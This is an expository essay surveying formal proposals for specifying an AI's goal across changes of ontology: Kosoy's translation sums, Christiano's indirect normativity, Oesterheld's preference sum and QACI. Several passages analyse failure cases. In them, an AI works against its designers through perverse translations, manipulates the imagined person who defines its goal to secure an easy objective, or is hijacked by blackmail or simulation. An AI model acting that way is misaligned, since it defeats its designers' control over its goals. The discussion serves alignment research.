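An updateless agent never discards universes that its observations rule out, so it cannot simply cross off the ones that contradict its physics. Kosoy supposes instead that the agent has made some observations *o*, which led it to a theory *T*, and that it is deciding only what to do in universes where it observes *o*. This is a simplification, since a full updateless agent would have to settle its behaviour in all universes at once. If π is a policy for those universes, its value is

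$$\mathrm{val}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_X U(x)\, d\mu(x) \;\Big|\; \text{the agent follows } \pi \text{ after } o\right]$$

As before, μ is the Solomonoff measure and the outer expectation covers the agent's logical uncertainty.

To use *T* here, the agent needs a probability measure μ_T over binary sequences. The laws of physics alone do not provide one, because they describe how a state changes and leave the initial state open. Kosoy therefore calls a theory incomplete until it includes a distribution over initial conditions, which she calls a cosmology. For instance, the rules of the Game of Life become a complete theory if each cell starts live or dead independently with equal probability. Any given block of nine cells then has a 2⁻⁹ (1 in 512) chance of starting as a particular glider pattern.

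The naive approximation puts μ_T in place of μ. Reconstructed from Kosoy's prose, and without any constant factor for the weight of *T* itself, it is

$$\mathrm{val}(\pi) \approx C + \mathbb{E}\left[\int_X U(x)\, d\mu_T(x) \;\Big|\; \pi\right]$$

The constant *C* stands for all the universes in which *T* is false. Treating it as a constant means ignoring any logical connection between those universes and the agent's policy.

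The approximation gives up part of what updateless decision theory was for. In counterfactual mugging, the agent still pays as long as μ_T includes both results of the coin toss. But if a predictor in a universe with different physics rewards agents that would pay in ours, the reward is part of *C* and the agent ignores it. An agent might accept this loss to make the calculation workable, but the approximation has another, worse fault.

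### One world in two encodings

Suppose universes are four bits long and the utility function is 1 for the sequence 1011 and 0 for all others. The designers chose 1011 because, in their encoding, it describes an event they want. The agent discovers a correct theory that uses another encoding, in which 0100 describes the event and 0101 describes its absence. The naive approximation gives both a utility of 0, so the agent doesn't care whether the event happens.

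The full average over the multiverse does not have this fault. It includes programs that generate the universe in the theory's encoding and then translate it into the designers' encoding, and these programs make the agent care about the event. The agent loses these translations when it adopts the theory. According to Kosoy, the terms that matter come from sequences that encode the universe in a way natural for the utility function, while μ_T contains only sequences that encode it in a way natural for the theory.

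In the original glider maximiser, the crisis was easy to notice because the utility function was undefined in a world of particles. Here the function returns a number for every sequence, so the calculation gives no sign that the number is no longer connected to the goal.

### Summing over translations

Kosoy calls her repair ontology decoupling. It puts the translations back in four steps:

1. Choose a set *S* of programs that turn one binary sequence into another. The set has to include the identity program, which leaves a sequence unchanged.
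2. Split up the Solomonoff measure. Some hypotheses consist of another hypothesis followed by a program in *S*. Remove these, and call the measure on the remaining hypotheses μ′. One can recover each removed hypothesis by applying some program *p* in *S* to a remaining one. This adds about *ℓ(p)* bits, the length of *p*, so it multiplies the weight by about 2 to the power −*ℓ(p)*.
3. Estimate the contribution of each translation separately, and then add up the estimates.
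4. Replace μ′ with μ_T and a constant, as in the naive approximation.

The second step gives

$$\int_X U(x)\, d\mu(x) \approx \sum_{p \in S} 2^{-\ell(p)} \int_X U(p(x))\, d\mu'(x)$$

Without the removal, a translated hypothesis would count twice, once in its own right and once as a translation of something else. The formula is approximate because the shortest program for a translated universe is not always exactly as long as the two parts combined.

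After all four steps, the value of a policy is

$$\mathrm{val}(\pi) \approx C + \sum_{p \in S} 2^{-\ell(p)}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\int_X U(p(x))\, d\mu_T(x) \;\Big|\; \pi\right]$$

The agent now uses its theory to predict what will happen, but applies the utility function to the translated prediction *p(x)* for every translation in the set.

The third step relies on the expectation of a sum being the sum of the expectations. This holds in ordinary probability theory, but not necessarily under logical uncertainty. Kosoy considers doubling a constant *X* that is hard to compute, such as the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Doubling takes some computation, so an agent with limited resources might not give 2*X* exactly twice its estimate of *X*, but it takes so little that the two should nearly agree.

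Her earlier post *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014) describes a model of logical uncertainty that shows how they could disagree. She credits the model to a forum user called Benja. The agent first treats every mathematical statement as a fair coin flip, then rules out combinations that lead to a contradiction within a certain length of proof. To estimate a number between 0 and 1, it multiplies the probability that each binary digit is 1 by that digit's place value and adds the results.

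Suppose the agent can prove that *X* begins with 0.01 in binary but knows nothing about the later digits. It then estimates *X* at 0.25 + 0.125, or 0.375. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left. An agent that can prove this for *X* estimates 2*X* at 0.75, which is correctly double its estimate of *X*. If the proof is too long for the agent, it treats every digit of 2*X* as a coin flip and estimates 2*X* at 0.5.

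Kosoy therefore requires the programs in *S*, taken together, to need little enough compute that the entire sum can come out of the expectation. Being able to multiply one term by a constant is not enough. The limit on compute depends on the agent's computing resources.

The fourth step needs *S* to be large, whereas the previous step needs its translations to be few and simple. If *S* lacks the program that turns the theory's encoding into the designers' encoding, μ′ still contains hypotheses that describe the agent's universe in the designers' encoding. Replacing μ′ with μ_T discards them, which repeats the naive mistake. Kosoy judges the final formula "plausible" for a suitable set, but does not prove that a set can meet both requirements, or bound the error if one does.

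### The four-bit case again

Let *S* contain three programs. The identity is 1 bit long, a program that flips every bit is 3 bits long, and a program that flips every bit and then changes the last one back is 6 bits long. The sum then works out as follows:

| Translation | Weight | The event, 0100, becomes | Its absence, 0101, becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1/2 | 0100 (utility 0) | 0101 (utility 0) |
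| Flip every bit | 1/8 | 1011 (utility 1) | 1010 (utility 0) |
| Flip every bit, then toggle the last | 1/64 | 1010 (utility 0) | 1011 (utility 1) |
| Weighted total | | 1/8 | 1/64 |

The agent again prefers the event, by a factor of eight. If one policy brings it about with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, their scores are about 0.114 and 0.038, so the agent chooses the first.

The designers would want the translation that flips every bit. The longer program is perverse because it turns the absence of the event into the sequence they value. The absence scores lower than the event only because this program is longer. If the program were 2 bits long, the absence would score 1/4 and the agent would try to prevent the event.

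Suppose the theory's encoding had been slightly different, with the designers' first three bits reversed and the last one kept, so that 0101 described the event and 0100 its absence. The faithful translation would then be the 6-bit program and the perverse one the 3-bit program, so the event would score 1/64 and its absence 1/8. The agent would work against its designers even though it had a correct theory, a correctly written utility function and the right translation in its set.

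Even a perverse translation that is outweighed can distort trade-offs. Suppose the designers add a second goal, recorded in separate bits and worth 0.95 where the event is worth 1. Only bit-flipping affects the second goal's score. If the agent can achieve only one of the two, the event scores 0.125. The second goal scores 0.95/8, or about 0.119, plus 1/64 for the absence of the event, for a total of about 0.134. The agent therefore picks the second goal, even though its designers value it less.

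A translation can also have a high weight without affecting any decision. A 2-bit program that ignores its input and always prints 1011 would add 1/4 to both columns of the table, more than any other program adds to either, but the difference between the columns would stay the same. Kosoy therefore calls a term dominant only if it accounts for most of how the total depends on the policy, regardless of the term's size. In her example, the theory describes the Game of Life and the utility function counts its gliders, but the two encode its histories differently. She expects the term for the re-encoding to dominate, and concludes that the ontology problem disappears.

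### Short and cheap translations

Kosoy's example is about as easy as such a case can be, because the theory and the goal concern the same cells. The faithful translation only has to rearrange bits, and a perverse one needs extra instructions. In a world of particles where a computer runs the Game of Life, the faithful translation needs many more instructions because it has to find the memory chip and read it. A perverse translation, like the extractor that rewards a raised left hand, might need to read only one easily located bit.

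Restricting *S* to programs that need little computation does not exclude such translations. A lone glider moves so regularly that a program can write out its entire history without simulating the rest of the grid. That program may well need less computation than the one that reads the chip.

The glider function from *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* offers some protection, because it penalises cells that break the rules. A translation has to produce a lawful Game of Life to score well, and a short program that scrambles bits at random will not do that. De Blanc's method has a more direct safeguard, since it compares the two models' predictions and rejects a map that gets the effects of the agent's actions wrong. Kosoy's sum makes no such comparison, so it needs no second model, which is an advantage when the old goal was defined for a world the agent never believed in.

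Colthurst's remark that new physics usually comes with a translation from the old gives some reason to expect that faithful translations will be short. It is less clear whether they will run quickly. A program that reads a chip's memory from an atom-by-atom description may be a few hundred bits long, but a gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²² atoms, so the program may have to work through an enormous list for every time step. Its weight is high enough to matter, but the agent may not be able to estimate its contribution separately, which the third step requires.

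The length of the translation also affects how the agent handles uncertainty about physics. Suppose two theories are equally simple and fit the observations equally well, but the faithful translation takes 3 bits for one and 13 bits for the other. A forecaster would consider them equally likely. Adding Kosoy's sums for the two theories makes gliders under the first count 1,024 times as much as gliders under the second, so the agent would act almost as though it knew the first theory to be true. The bound on changes of encoding allows distortions of this size. They cancel out when every option uses the same theory, but not when the agent is choosing between theories.

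### Where the agent is

The formula depends on the policy only if something in the theory's world depends on the agent's code. A description of particles does not identify which of them make up the agent, or how the rest would appear to it. Kosoy notes that realistic theories come with an explanation of how their ontology relates to the world we experience, and that her formalism does not yet cover this explanation.

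Her 2014 post, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, had used an innate model *N* to handle both the agent's location and the ontology of its goal. The post proposes measuring a program's intelligence by the value of deciding to install that program in a given robot. The builders supply *N*, a first guess about the world that includes the machine on which the agent runs. For example, *N* might be a universal Turing machine with sensory registers whose contents the model leaves open. The builders also write the utility function in terms of *N*, so the agent starts out knowing where it is and what its goal refers to.

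The agent must be able to learn that *N* is wrong, but it cannot start with no confidence in it, because nobody can program a machine without some idea of how the machine works. Kosoy therefore gives the agent a confidence time τ and weights each hypothesis *H* by

$$2^{-L(H)}\left(1 - e^{-t(H)/\tau}\right)$$

where *L(H)* is the length of the hypothesis in bits and *t(H)* is the time for which it agrees with *N*. If τ is 100 steps, a hypothesis that departs from *N* after one step keeps about 1% of its usual weight. One that departs after 100 steps keeps 63%, and one that lasts 1,000 steps keeps nearly all of it.

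This arrangement does not prevent ontological crises. Kosoy gives the example of an agent whose innate model doesn't include the possibility that its machine could be destroyed. When the agent discovers that it is mortal, it isn't obvious how the resulting crisis would end. The agent might conclude that the machine's "ghost" will go on having random sensations. A similar problem arises in counterfactual mugging if the agent exists in only one of the two universes. A utility function written in terms of *N* cannot handle the other universe properly, because a simple *N* assumes that the agent exists.

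Kosoy replaced the model within weeks because she saw that an agent that discovered even a small violation of *N* at a very early time would have no grounds for trusting its own mind. This would happen, for instance, if *N* described a human brain in terms of particle physics and the agent turned out to be a simulation of molecules. In the new version, *N* no longer supplied the ontology for the goal, so she needed utility functions defined on the whole Level IV multiverse. She used the glider construction to define them.

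After the goal's ontology was separated from the agent's location, the location still needed its own treatment. *The Role of Physics in UDT* is labelled Part I, and Kosoy promised that the next post would explain a "Cartesian approximation", which would separate the agent from the rest of the universe. Later posts were to apply the formalism to quantum mechanics (Tegmark's Level III) and eternal inflation (Level II).

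The promised post apparently never appeared, since the forum's list of posts that mention Part I contains only Part I's predecessor. In March 2015, Kosoy published *Identity and quining in UDT*, on a related question. An updateless agent usually identifies itself by its source code and looks for whatever in the world computes the same thing. She objected that the builders of an AI know where it is, for example inside a certain robot, so they have no reason to let it regard itself as something else that runs the same code.

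Kosoy illustrated the danger with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the boxes according to what an updateless agent would do, regardless of who is playing. An updateless agent cannot tell this apart from the usual problem, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Any player that takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. One commenter saw nothing special in this, since one can invent a problem that specifically penalises any given decision method. Kosoy answered that the payoff in her problem depends only on what the player chooses, and that a good theory should handle such problems.

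As a remedy, she proposed that the agent identify itself by its origin, as the output of the program or person that built it. Dai objected that an agent with more computing power than its builder could simulate the builder and find out what it had produced. The agent would then have to reason from statements it knew to be false to consider any other choice. Kosoy suggested that the agent could limit itself to its builder's computing power for this part of the reasoning. She also thought it unrealistic for programmers to write a formal model of themselves into an AI, and promised another post on how to do without one. Years later, she returned to the agent's place in the world in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory about which computations a universe runs.

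### A goal already written down

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two ways an agent built to produce diamonds can go wrong. Its designers may not know what a carbon atom ultimately is, because they don't know what the universe is made of. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to find the diamonds in the agent's model of the world.

Ontology decoupling mainly addresses the second problem. If the designers have a precise definition of a diamond in one encoding, the agent can apply it to a theory in another encoding without anyone pointing out the diamonds, as long as the faithful translation is short and takes little computation. It can also help with the first problem, because the designers could define diamonds in a simplified world made of atoms and use the translations to connect that world to quarks or strings. But they would have to specify the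 simplified world down to the exact bits, and they would be relying on a short program to find it in physics they did not yet know.

The method gives its worst results when the goal refers to something that has no counterpart in the new theory. Under de Blanc's criterion, an agent that values souls is indifferent between all its options, but under Kosoy's sum it may not be. Translations that put a soul in every body, or in none, add the same amount for every policy as long as the policies don't change the number of bodies, so they cancel out. The choice then depends on whichever short programs happen to connect souls with something the agent can change. The agent would pursue an accidental goal, perhaps with great determination, even though it has no good reason to prefer any action.

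To capture human preferences, the designers' encoding would have to describe a world of people, emotions and relationships. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* locates these concepts in an innate model of reality that people inherit or form in early childhood. An agent with such a utility function would care about anything that a short program can decode into those concepts, including biological humans and whole-brain emulations. Kosoy describes the innate model only in words, but decoupling requires a function that returns a number for every sequence of bits.

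## Locating human values inside mathematics (2012–2023)

A program can recognise a glider by comparing a block of cells with a list of 16 patterns, one for each combination of the glider's four phases and four directions of travel. Nobody can write such a list for people, happiness or friendship. Dai's argument for translating human preferences into mathematics once and for all assumes that a good translation exists, but by 2012 he doubted that one exists even for the physics we already know.

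### A robot that collects spare change

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Dai imagines a robot that finds spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects with shapes and colours that obey something like school physics, along with a rough psychology for people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects as input, so when it receives a list of particles it returns an error and the robot crashes.

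Dai thinks people resemble the robot. Our everyday models divide the world into Self, Other People and Dumb Matter. They represent pain as a label attached to a person, and our preferences depend on that label. Someone can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the others, whereas an agent that models the world as particles would first need a detailed description of itself.

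People don't crash when they learn physics because they keep their everyday model and borrow formulas from physics when these help with a prediction. Dai calls this clever, since nobody has to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. But he doubts it will still work if people can copy themselves or merge into group minds. A commenter gave the example of someone who wants to weigh everyone's views equally and has to decide how many votes a person gets after making many copies of themselves.

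The believer who loses faith in God is a milder case. Dai pointed out that the new ontology is the old one with the number of gods set to zero. A commenter objected that if someone ranks God's displeasure above every other evil, losing faith leaves them with only the considerations they used to ignore. Dai questioned whether anyone has such a ranking, because religious people often break what they believe are God's commands.

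Dai also took seriously the possibility that our values have no acceptable translation. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so the translation would have to follow from some principle. But evolution put our everyday models together haphazardly, and there may be no principled way to get from them to physics. In that case, Dai thought, nihilism would be a legitimate response. A commenter thought the problem was instead that too many translations are possible, since requiring the robot to go on collecting change in familiar surroundings still leaves many of them open. The two problems are similar, because if many translations pass every test, choosing one is arbitrary, and Dai expected people to reject an arbitrary choice.

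Another commenter denied that the utility function ever becomes undefined. Suppose *m* is the process by which the state of the world *w* produces a model in someone's head, and *v* is the process that turns the model into a judgement. Then

$$U(w) = v(m(w))$$

already assigns a value to states of the world. On this view, the trouble starts only when people examine the combined procedure and find things in it they want to change. Dai asked what *m* could be, since it has to accept any possible state of the world. Eyes and brains supply it in ordinary life, but a Level IV universe may contain neither.

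Vague boundaries are usually harmless. As Dai remarked in the same discussion, it rarely matters whether a marble carving counts as an apple. But if pain is a term in the utility function, we can't ignore the question of what counts as pain.

Four proposals try to define a goal precisely despite these difficulties. Each must pick out the intended person, or some record connected with that person, from the vast number of mathematical patterns that might fit the same definition.

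### People in place of gliders

Kosoy's innate human model would take the place of the Game of Life in her utility function. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* does not give the resulting formula. Carried over term by term from the glider maximiser's, it would be

$$U(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\big[\,v(h,t) - c\, b(h,t)\,\big], \qquad h = f^{-1}(x)$$

where *h* is now a history of people, their emotions and their interactions. The term *v* measures how well things go for them at step *t*, and *b* measures how far the history breaks the regularities of the innate model.

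Neither term has a definition yet. Unlike the Game of Life, the innate model has only loose rules, such as that people usually get angry when someone insults them, so *b* must allow many exceptions. The more exceptions it allows, the more decodings of the universe will pass as histories of people. One commenter noted that some random noise could plausibly count as a history of the Game of Life, and the problem is worse for a model with looser rules.

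This excess of decodings reminded Kosoy of dust theory. The theory comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which a computer runs the moments of a simulated man's life out of order and in scattered places, and he notices nothing. He concludes that the computer is unnecessary, because some rule will always pick out the moments of his life from the "dust". If all such rules counted equally, every possible life would be present everywhere, and no action could make good lives more common.

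Kosoy's weights rule out the extreme version. To read a person's life from the random motions of atoms in a wall, a decoder needs a table that matches each motion to a moment of the life, and the table takes about as many bits as the life itself. If the table takes a billion bits, and a program that reads a real person's life from their brain takes a million, the wall's weight is about 2^999,000,000 times smaller than the brain's.

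Short decoders are a more serious problem, as they were for the glider maximiser. If the innate model represents happiness as a label on a person, as Dai suggested, a program can write the label without finding a brain. Suppose that reading emotions from real brains takes 10,000 bits, but a 5,000-bit program can write a society of stick figures and make them happy whenever a certain lamp is on. An agent with this utility function would devote itself to keeping the lamp on. The designers could require more of a person, such as the ability to remember, plan and hold grudges, and each requirement would lengthen the program that writes the stick figures. But to choose the right requirements, they would already need to know much of what defines a person.

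Kosoy wanted some of the extra decodings, such as those of whole-brain emulations. Her function would treat a copied person the same way. This resolves the question about copies that everyday models leave open, although the result depends on how many bits it takes to locate each copy.

### A person's answer as the definition

Philosophers and programmers who try to write down human values soon find that, as *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out, people do not agree on what the phrase means. Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying a way to find the right goal instead of specifying the goal. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this idea into a mathematical definition. As forum discussions describe it, the definition works in four steps:

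1. Record in detail what a particular person perceives and how they respond.
2. Define a model of the person as the simplest program that fits the record.
3. Define an imaginary environment in which the model can think for as long as it likes, with the help of an enormously powerful computer.
4. Let the utility be the number defined by whatever the model finally writes down.

The whole process is defined mathematically, so nobody has to run it. Its result is a constant that the agent can influence through Nesov's ambient control. For instance, the imagined person might write a formula that adds up the value of every universe in which a program runs the agent's code. That person would then have to solve the ontology problem, but would have unlimited time to do it.

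Christiano thought the definition was the first precise specification of a goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when pursued without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

An agent with limited computing power would have to estimate the outcome. A defender of the scheme hoped that an agent as clever as we are could reason about it as we do, perhaps by watching people or asking them. But the agent would then have to draw conclusions about an imaginary computation from what it sees around it, and the defender was unsure whether it would make the assumptions this requires. If it did, it might also conclude that it lived in a simulation whose owner had perverse motives. Another reader worried that estimating the outcome might take so much computation that the agent would "eat the universe" to get it.

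The second step has to pick out the person, and Christiano had already explained in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) how such a step can fail. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour is essentially that description. For example, it might take 10¹⁵ bits to describe a brain directly, but only 10,000 to state the laws of physics, the initial conditions and where to find the brain. The shorter program reproduces the record of the person's behaviour perfectly, but it contains no separate model of the person.

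That becomes a problem when the model receives an input that the real person never received. A program that replays the history of the universe and ignores its inputs fits the record just as well as a program that responds to them. In the imaginary environment, the replaying program would answer every question with whatever the real person did next. Christiano described a similar hazard if an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person. The simplest program that fits the record might then include the simulator, who could decide what the person does once the record ends.

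*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* makes a different criticism, that Christiano had formalised how to hand the problem safely to simulated people but not how to solve it. The post recommends working out the human decision procedure through neuroscience, idealising it by its own standards, and giving the result to the AI. In the original discussion, a critic compared Christiano's approach to building a city on the moon devoted to fighting global warming. Someone replied that the AI would not need such a city, since it only has to reason about what the process would produce.

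The reply addresses the resources needed but not the problem of translating human values into physics. If Dai's fear is correct and no principled translation exists, unlimited time will not help the imagined person find one. Readers also asked how clever the person has to be, since a village fool would fail and nobody knows whether an ordinary researcher would succeed. Others thought the environment might make the person's values strange. One critic argued that since we can already describe such failures from outside, the output cannot *be* the definition of human values. This objection is weaker against Christiano's actual claim, which was only that the outcome would not obviously be terrible.

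Another problem arises if the imagined person reasons about what the AI will do. The AI's decisions then affect the person's answer, and the AI might use this influence to obtain a goal that is easy to achieve. A participant answered that the person should take no input from the AI and avoid simulating it, at least until they understand it well enough to do so safely.

*An argument against indirect normativity* prompted discussion of a related danger, in which a distant agent takes control of the AI by blackmail. One respondent accepted that this could happen to an AI whose designers had not prepared for it, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to describe a design that would never give in. But the respondent did not think this weakness was specific to Christiano's method, because any AI that decides by logical consequences faces the same threat.

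### Inferring goals with Bayes' theorem

*Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) formalised the view that we should satisfy the preferences of everyone who has them, added together, so it did not need a chosen person. Economists had formalised preference utilitarianism before, but they started from a list of agents with known utility functions. A purely physical world has no such list, because agents are made of the same stuff as everything else and their preferences result from physical processes inside them.

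Oesterheld's worlds are generalised cellular automata. Each has a countable set of cells, a finite set of cell states, and a rule that turns each state of the whole world into the next. Under this rule, a cell's next state can depend on cells other than its neighbours. A structure is any finite set of cells with their current states, such as a glider or an empty patch of grid.

To decide what a structure wants, Oesterheld imagines finding some very odd organism and putting it in different environments. If it increases the same quantity in all of them, perhaps that quantity is what it wants. But almost everything increases entropy, so an increase in entropy tells us little about what an organism wants. We should also be suspicious of a goal so specific that it seems made to fit the organism. Bayes' theorem captures all three intuitions. Writing *sᵢ* for the event that structure *s* exists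 at time step *i*, the probability that its goal is to maximise *u* is

$$P(u \mid s_i) = \frac{P(s_i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s_i)}$$

Here *P(u)* is the prior plausibility of the goal, which could be higher for goals with shorter programs. *P(sᵢ | u)* is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would have put this structure there at that time. The chooser need not exist. Oesterheld treats "*u* is the goal of this structure" and "maximising *u* was the goal of whoever chose this structure" as the same hypothesis, because the second describes a process that could have generated the data.

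A block of nine cells can be in 512 states. Suppose there are only three possible goals. Someone with no preference picks each state with probability 1/512. Someone who wants many live cells later picks a certain active pattern with probability 1/16 and never picks the empty block. Someone who wants few live cells does the reverse.

| Goal | Prior | Probability, given the active pattern | Probability, given the empty block |
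|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 1/2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Many live cells | 1/4 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Few live cells | 1/4 | 0 | 0.94 |

A structure's welfare is the average of the possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. Adding up the welfare of every structure at every time step gives the value of a complete history *h*:

$$W(h) = \sum_i \sum_{s \text{ in } h(i)} \sum_u P(u \mid s_i)\, u(h)$$

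The formula applies to any cellular world and doesn't require a definition of a person. The sum includes every structure, and Oesterheld relies on meaningless ones having a high probability only for constant utility functions. These functions give every history the same value, so they don't affect the comparison.

In the table, the formula wrongly attributes a desire for emptiness to the empty block, with a probability of 0.94, because the block is exactly what someone who wanted emptiness would choose. A mostly empty universe contains far more empty blocks than people, and their supposed wishes could determine what counts as a good history. Oesterheld warned that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate, and noted that this is hard to check because no program can compute the formula. A better prior might remove the empty blocks, but someone would have to design it.

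Summing over all finite sets of cells creates another difficulty. A person made of 1,000 cells contains 1,000 structures that lack one cell and 499,500 that lack two. If most of these have nearly the same inferred goals, the formula counts one person an enormous number of times, and bigger people more often than smaller ones. It also counts each person again at every time step.

Oesterheld left several other choices open. The functions *u* and 2*u* describe the same preferences, but 2*u* counts for twice as much when added to other people's utility functions. One possible convention is to restrict every utility function to values between 0 and 1. The total may be infinite, so he suggested comparing two histories term by term, though the order of the terms can then affect the result. The probability *P(sᵢ | u)* also depends on what a rational chooser would do, and decision theorists disagree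 about that.

The ontology problem returns when someone wants to use the formula in our universe. Oesterheld acknowledged that they must first translate it into our laws of physics. This is at least a clearer task than translating "happiness", because the terms to translate are cells, states and time steps.

MetaEthical.AI, a later project, narrows the search by starting from brains. According to *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including adult human brains. The AI then selects a decision algorithm for each brain as part of working out that brain's beliefs and values. This excludes empty blocks, but the method requires someone to have already located the brains.

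### What would have followed from a different file

Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", goes back to consulting a person but looks for a computer file instead of a brain. In Leake's first version, the AI generates a large random file, called the question, and sends it to its user. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back a file with an answer. The AI begins to pursue a goal only after it receives this file, and the goal depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different.

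The other question might be a request for a good way to score the AI's actions. One day is a short time for moral philosophy, but the user's reply can include notes from the first day and instructions to ask another question. A chain of such imaginary days can last as long as necessary. The real exchange ends before the AI starts pursuing its goal, so the AI cannot influence it by ordinary means.

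Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, set out the mathematics in 2023. Their definition considers every universe that a universal quantum Turing machine can compute, and searches all the states of those universes for a known string of bits, which they call a blob. To locate a blob is to find two programs. The first, *f*, splits a complete state of the world, ω, into the blob and everything else, τ. The second, *g*, combines τ with any other blob of the same length *n* and returns an altered world. With some notation left out, the weight of a location is

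$$\mathrm{Loc} = \sum_{f,\,g,\,\omega} K^-(f,g)\;\delta(\omega)\;\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{b'} \frac{S\big(\omega,\, g(b',\tau)\big)}{R(g)+R(f)}$$

The second sum runs over every blob *b′* that could replace the original. Each factor in the formula penalises a different kind of false match:

- *K⁻(f, g)* is higher for simpler programs. Without it, *f* could contain the blob and "find" it in any world at all. The signature that Leake and Persson use for answers is 2³¹ bits long, or about 268 megabytes, and the question must be longer still. A program that smuggled in the question would therefore need more than two billion bits.
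- δ(ω) is the weight of the world-state, which is higher for states that closely follow an earlier reference point. For each pair of programs, only the states with the highest δ count. This is meant to stop an attacker from capturing the search by making copies of the file later.
- *S* measures how much of its past the altered world shares with the original. It penalises a *g* that changes the file and scrambles the rest of the world as well.
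- *R(g)* and *R(f)* are the programs' running times, so slow decoders count for less.

The search uses two other large blobs as landmarks, one recorded before the question and one after it but before the AI starts. These might help the AI work out which universe it is in and where in that universe it is. After locating the question, the formula replaces it with a different one and searches the altered world's future for the answer.

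Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the formula recognises it by a signature, a long string computed from both the answer and the altered question. A commenter complained that the post was "heavy on math but light on explaining" and that the signature seemed to have no purpose. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* gives the reasons for the design. Without a signature, any stretch of memory of the right length could pass as an answer.

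A dishonest *f* could still take an irrelevant stretch of memory, compute a valid signature for it and output both. Leake and Persson therefore made the signature slow to compute, and hoped to find a formal way to check that *f* and *g* do not compute it. The added time helps only if it is large compared with an honest decoder's running time. Suppose an honest decoder needs 10²⁰ steps to find a file in a description of the world. A signature that takes 10¹⁵ steps adds almost nothing to the total, so it barely reduces the cheat's weight. If the signature takes 10³⁰ steps, that weight falls by a factor of ten billion.

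Backup copies of the question cause another problem. A copy on a disk that nobody reads fits the definition well, because it contains the right bits and replacing them leaves the world's past intact. But replacing them would not change what the user sees, so no genuine answer to the new question would follow, and the search would find only false answers with low weights. The formula then rescales the weights for each question location to total 1, because Leake and Persson did not want to penalise locations whose answers are hard to find. This gives the backup's false answers as much influence as the backup's location has.

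The false answers might largely cancel out. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which describes an earlier version, concedes that the decoding programs would return garbage in the vast majority of worlds, but the hope was that the correct cases would agree often enough to stand out. In the later version, each answer is a formula that scores every possible action of the AI from 0 to 1, and the AI looks for an action with a high combined score. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, but Leake and Persson also considered a bargaining rule that would make it harder for one formula to gain influence by threatening the others.

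Christiano's first hazard, that the simplest description of a person is a description of the whole universe, does not affect this method, because the formula uses the whole universe anyway, with the person inside it. Finding the right file is still difficult, and *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, an index kept by Leake's research group Orthogonal, lists the "blob location problem" as a separate topic.

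### A copy in someone else's hands

The four methods can be compared using a thought experiment in which a distant civilisation simulates the designers' world exactly until the designers record the chosen person or send the question. The civilisation then controls what happens in the simulation. Nothing in the recorded data distinguishes the original person from the copy.

| Method | How it treats the copy | What the civilisation gains |
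|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's innate model | As another person, who counts for more if easier to locate | More weight for people it puts in easily specified places |
| Christiano's imagined person | As the chosen person, if the simplest program that fits the record runs through the simulation | Control of the whole goal |
| Oesterheld's sum | As more structures with preferences | More weight for preferences it chooses to create |
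| QACI | As another possible location of the question | A share of the score equal to the copy's share of the weight |

The copy is a person too, so Kosoy's and Oesterheld's methods arguably should include it. They can still give it too much weight, but they don't need to single out the original. Christiano and Leake want one particular person's answer, so their methods must tell the original from the copy. QACI limits the damage if it averages the scores, because a civilisation with 10% of the weight then controls only 10% of the average. Christiano's second step has no such limit if it selects a single simplest program.

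Leake and Persson considered having the user's answer assign values to whole worlds instead of actions. The AI might then give little weight to hijacked simulations because it has little power over the future there, but they were not sure this would help. Preferring earlier copies of the file does not solve the problem either, because an exact simulation reproduces the question at the same point in its history. Some program in the multiverse runs a civilisation that creates such simulations, so the designers are protected only if that program has a low enough weight, which nobody has shown.

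## Events and computations instead of complete worlds (2020–2026)

Kosoy's 2015 function assigns a utility to an infinite sequence of bits, and Oesterheld's sum assigns a value to a complete history of cells. In everyday life, people prefer a dry picnic to a wet one without comparing two histories of the cosmos. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argued that a perfectly rational agent doesn't need to compare complete histories either.

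### The view Demski attacked

Demski called his target reductive utility. It has three parts:

- An agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, which consist of some basic stuff such as quarks or strings.
- Its utility function assigns a number to each configuration.
- A program can compute that number to any desired accuracy.

He put this view together himself, admitted it might be a straw man, and later said he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration. But Kosoy's glider function has all three features, with bits as the basic stuff.

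Demski objects that complete worlds put too much into the utility function. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function needs a beauty detector that works on quarks. A complete configuration also leaves nothing else to be unsure about. An agent that knew every physical fact about an octopus could no longer wonder how much the octopus's pain matters, unless the answer followed from those facts.

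His other complaint is that requiring a program to compute utility rules out some simple goals. In his version of the procrastination paradox, pressing a button on any day has a utility of 10, and never pressing it has a utility of −10. No program can compute this utility function, because no finite part of a history can show that the agent never presses the button. Demski acknowledged that a defender of reductive utility might be glad to lose this goal, but he did not want a definition of rationality to exclude preferences that people might have.

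### Values for events

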